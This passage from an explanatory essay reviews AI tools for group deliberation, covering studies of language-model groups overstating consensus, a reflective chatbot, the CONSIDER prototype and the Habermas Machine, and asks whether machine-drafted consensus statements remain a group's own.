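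Agents may also agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared human groups with groups of language models standing in for the same people. With one model, 86% of the artificial groups reached full consensus, compared with 24% of the human groups (52% on a more generous count). A user of Habermolt can withdraw her agent's words at any time, but this does little to protect her if she never reads them.

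Other researchers have built machines that ask questions and leave the arguing to people. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss one of three policies, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they believed, what they knew and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without a chatbot, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

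Discussions that followed the chatbot scored higher on a standard index that rewards giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. About 62% of those groups scored above the median group in the video condition. Written reflection alone made no detectable difference. The improvement came from groups whose members disagreed at the outset, which is where people would want it. However, the language model that served as the chatbot also graded the discussions. The researchers checked its scores against another model and a sample of human ratings, but an independent grader would have been better.

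The chatbot did not seem to push people towards a particular view. Over the whole experiment, opinions moved by about the same amount in all three conditions. People who had used the chatbot changed their minds before the discussion, and the others changed theirs during it.

*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CONSIDER, a prototype from Oxford that is not meant to produce agreement. Its designers intend it for disputes such as abortion, where they think there may be no principled middle ground. They took their aim from John Stuart Mill, who argued that an opposing view may be true or partly true, and that even a false one helps people understand their own.

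The user picks a specific question, and one AI agent helps her state her belief, how strongly she holds it, and her reasons. She confirms or corrects its summary. Before the argument begins, a separate agent writes a profile of someone who disagrees, so that the opponent does not gradually give way to her. A third agent argues from that profile and tries to find out whether the two sides differ over facts or values. Finally, she gets an analysis of where they agreed and disagreed, and how willing she was to admit uncertainty.

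Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026, but nobody has yet tested whether it helps. Its designers list several ways it might do harm. Users might prefer it to arguing with real people, adopt the machine's wording of their own beliefs, or treat the exchange as a contest and leave more entrenched. The opposing views it presents might also be narrower than those real opponents hold.

### Whether a drafted consensus is the group's own

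These tools differ in how much of the work they leave to people. CONSIDER and the reflective chatbot leave the user to reach a conclusion, although their questions may influence it. Habermolt's agents can state a user's opinion, rank the alternatives and help choose the winner before she has heard of the debate. The Habermas Machine falls in between. Participants write the opinions, rank the drafts and criticise the winning draft, and any of them can refuse to endorse the result.

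Even so, the machine has considerable influence, because whoever drafts the options shapes the choice. In one set of groups in Tessler and colleagues' 2024 experiments, participants picked the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of their current view in two thirds of rounds. This might be because the process helped them think, or because the statement was better written than what they had produced in five minutes.

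A statement that everyone endorses may also leave the dispute unresolved. When Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a common statement, none was best at both reflecting participants' views and giving a policymaker something to act on. Statements close to everyone's views tended to be general, while those that named an actor or a deadline lost some support. A group might unanimously agree that young people deserve a voice in politics and still have to decide whether sixteen-year-olds can vote.

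If a group accepts a statement drafted by a machine and goes on to make a decision, its members remain responsible for that decision, much as a parliament is responsible for a law that its clerks drafted. Researchers could test separately whether the members exercised their own judgement. A week later, they could ask each participant to explain the statement, without the machine's help, to someone who rejects it, and to say what she gave up in accepting it. If she can do both, it matters little that a machine wrote the statement.
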